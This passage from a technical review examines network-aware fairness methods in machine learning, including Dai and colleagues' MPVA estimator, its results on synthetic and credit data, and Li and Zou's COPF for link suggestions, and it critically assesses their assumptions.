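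The formula fails if background factors depend on colour. Suppose people have many friends if they have S = 1, are outgoing, or both. Half of people are outgoing, regardless of S, and being outgoing adds 2 to savings. Among people with many friends, everyone with S = 0 is outgoing, but only half of those with S = 1 are. Comparing people of the same colour therefore understates the effect of S by 1. Ignoring colour doesn't generally solve the problem, because the comparison then mixes the effect of S with that of having more friends. Dai and colleagues use a known graphical test to show that when S, colour and background factors are related in this way, the effect is not identifiable in general, meaning that models with different effects can produce the same data.

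Graph Independence doesn't rule out latent homophily either. In the two-school example, everyone has four friends, so everyone has the same colour and the condition holds automatically. Yet changing everyone's S from 0 to 1 would add 6 to savings if friends have influence and 2 if they don't. The proof excludes such cases by also assuming that colour accounts for every non-causal association between S and x. A lender that hasn't recorded family wealth can't check this assumption.

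### The MPVA estimator

In a large network, many colours belong to only a few people, and perhaps none of them lives in a neighbourhood where everyone has the same S. In that case, the formula has nothing to average. Dai and colleagues therefore fit a model, the Message Passing Variational Autoencoder for Causal Inference (MPVA), that can extrapolate from mixed neighbourhoods to uniform ones.

A message-passing network first learns to summarise the S values around each person in a number or vector a, by predicting the person's features from it. An autoencoder then learns to compress each person's features into a code v, given a, and to reconstruct the features from v and a. If this worked perfectly for Ana, the program would go through these steps:

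1. Her savings are 5 and her a is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the encoder infers that v is 4.
2. The program sets everyone's S to 1 and recalculates a, which is now 2 + 4 = 6.
3. The decoder combines v and the new a to give savings of 10.

When everyone's S is set to 0, a is 0 and her savings are 4. To train a fair classifier, Dai and colleagues generate everyone's features in both worlds and penalize the difference between the average predictions. Unlike GEAR, MPVA changes everyone's S at once.

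### Results on partly artificial data

Dai and colleagues tested MPVA on two datasets based on real credit records. They randomly assigned each person's S, with a probability that depended on the person's record, and then used a neural network with random weights to shift everyone's features according to the S values around them. Because they knew this process, they could calculate the true network effect, which is the difference in a classifier's rate of positive predictions between a world where everyone has S = 1 and one where everyone has S = 0.

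In the second dataset, the sensitive attribute had a true effect of 0.6884 on an ordinary graph network's predictions, so the rate of positive predictions would differ by 69 percentage points between the two worlds. MPVA estimated this effect at 0.6721. A standard causal measure, which treats each person as a separate record, gave only 0.0461, and the demographic parity gap was 0.0832. The next table compares this network with three models, each trained to be fair by a different measure.

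| Model | Accuracy | Bias by the measure used in training | True network effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 97.2% | – | 0.6884 |
| Trained for demographic parity | 88.3% | 0.0091 | 0.1868 |
| Trained for the standard causal measure | 90.9% | 0.0069 | 0.6977 |
| Trained with MPVA | 94.9% | 0.0019 | 0.0073 |

The model trained on the standard measure looks almost perfectly fair by that measure, but its true network effect is slightly larger than the ordinary network's. In the first dataset, training for demographic parity more than doubled the true effect, from 0.1960 to 0.4219. MPVA reduced it to 0.0010.

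These results show that a method that ignores neighbours can miss nearly all of an effect that comes through them. They are weaker evidence on whether MPVA would work on real data, because the artificial data satisfy its conditions by construction. Dai and colleagues also added to the process a term that multiplies a by the background factor u. The estimate was off by 0.0075 when the term's strength was 0 and by 0.1142 when it was 1. They describe this as a violation of their conditions, but an equation with such a product still has the form x = f(a, u). The experiment therefore doesn't test hidden homophily, but it shows that the estimator can go wrong without it.

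In another experiment, influence could travel up to three steps, and MPVA was most accurate when its message-passing network had three layers. Someone using real data would have to guess how many layers to use.

### An average over two extreme worlds

A true effect of 0.0073 means that the rate of positive predictions would be almost the same in both worlds. Individual predictions could still differ, since opposite effects on different people can cancel in the average. The measure is therefore much weaker than counterfactual fairness, which applies to each person.

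MPVA generates features for each person in both worlds, so one could count how many predictions change, but Dai and colleagues report only the average. Counting the changes would require stronger assumptions, because even without a network, equations that fit the same data can give different counterfactual predictions for the same person.

### Results on real credit data

Nobody knows the true effect of sex, the sensitive attribute in both the German credit and credit-default data, so Dai and colleagues used MPVA's own estimate to compare the methods.

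| Method | German: accuracy | German: estimated effect | Credit default: accuracy | Credit default: estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 97.6% | 0.608 | 81.9% | 0.071 |
| NIFTY | 81.1% | 0.999 | 79.3% | 0.098 |
| GEAR | 97.2% | 0.367 | 80.8% | 0.028 |
| MPVA | 92.8% | 0.003 | 80.5% | 0.004 |

MPVA has an advantage because its training minimises the same estimate that the comparison uses, so it will score well even if the estimate is wrong. The German accuracies are also far above the roughly 70% that Qian and colleagues found for graph methods, so the two experiments must have differed in some important way.

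The estimated effects are hard to interpret as influence between clients, because these links also only join clients with similar accounts or payment records. It is unclear how one client's sex could change the finances of a stranger with a similar account. An association between a client's features and the sex of linked clients could arise just because linked clients are similar.

Dai and colleagues argue that Graph Independence holds for these data because they computed the links from a separate subset of the features, but using separate features doesn't guarantee independence. Someone's income may affect both the payment records that determine the links and the other features that the classifier uses, in which case background factors and network position are related.

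### Networks that change over time

Randomisation helps separate influence from homophily, but observing a network for longer isn't enough by itself. Shalizi and Thomas's argument still holds even if traits and friendships change.

Li and Zou use it in COPF to estimate how much showing a suggested contact increases the chance of a link. In each round of their experiments, a user appears and the platform chooses ten suggestions from up to 201 candidates. At first, it chooses all ten at random in 20% of rounds, which gives every candidate at least a 1% chance of being shown. After a policy change, it does so in only 2% of rounds, and the minimum chance falls to 0.1%. The platform records each candidate's chance of being shown.

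These chances correct the errors of a model that predicts links. If the platform shows a suggestion, the estimate for that suggestion is

predicted chance + (outcome − predicted chance) / chance of being shown

where the outcome is 1 if the link forms and 0 if it doesn't. If the platform doesn't show the suggestion, the estimate is just the predicted chance. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of a link, the true chance is 40%, and the platform shows the suggestion 10% of the time. The estimate is 7.3 if the platform shows it and a link forms, −2.7 if it shows it and no link forms, and 0.3 otherwise. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these average exactly 0.4, so the method corrects the model's error. But individual estimates vary widely, and the variation grows as the chance of being shown shrinks.

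Li and Zou assume that a suggestion affects only links within a fixed number of steps in the network and within a fixed number of later rounds, and that dependence on the past fades. Their margin of error grows with the square root of κ + 1, where κ is the largest number of other records on which any one record depends, so the margin is ten times as wide when κ is 99 as when it is 0. COPF estimates the effect of changing one suggestion while the platform chooses the others as usual, so it doesn't show what would happen if the platform changed all its suggestions at once.

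COPF helped most clearly on an artificial stream of 200,000 events into which Li and Zou had built a bias between groups of users. With one of the three prediction models they tried, it reduced the average gap in benefit after the policy change from 0.0103 to 0.0076, and the worst gap from 0.0477 to 0.0274. Ranking quality also rose, from 0.142 to 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. In records of Wikipedia edits, COPF reduced the average gap in the final phase from 0.0090 to 0.0067 with another model. In a stream of product reviews, the gap was already 0.0030, and COPF barely changed it.

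The two real streams contain no sensitive attributes, so Li and Zou divided the nodes into groups by whether their ID number was odd or even. A smaller gap between such groups shows that the controls work, but not that they reduce discrimination. The experiments also couldn't test the assumptions about interference. A link forms only if the platform shows a user the next contact on a list fixed in advance, so earlier suggestions can't change whom the user wants to contact.
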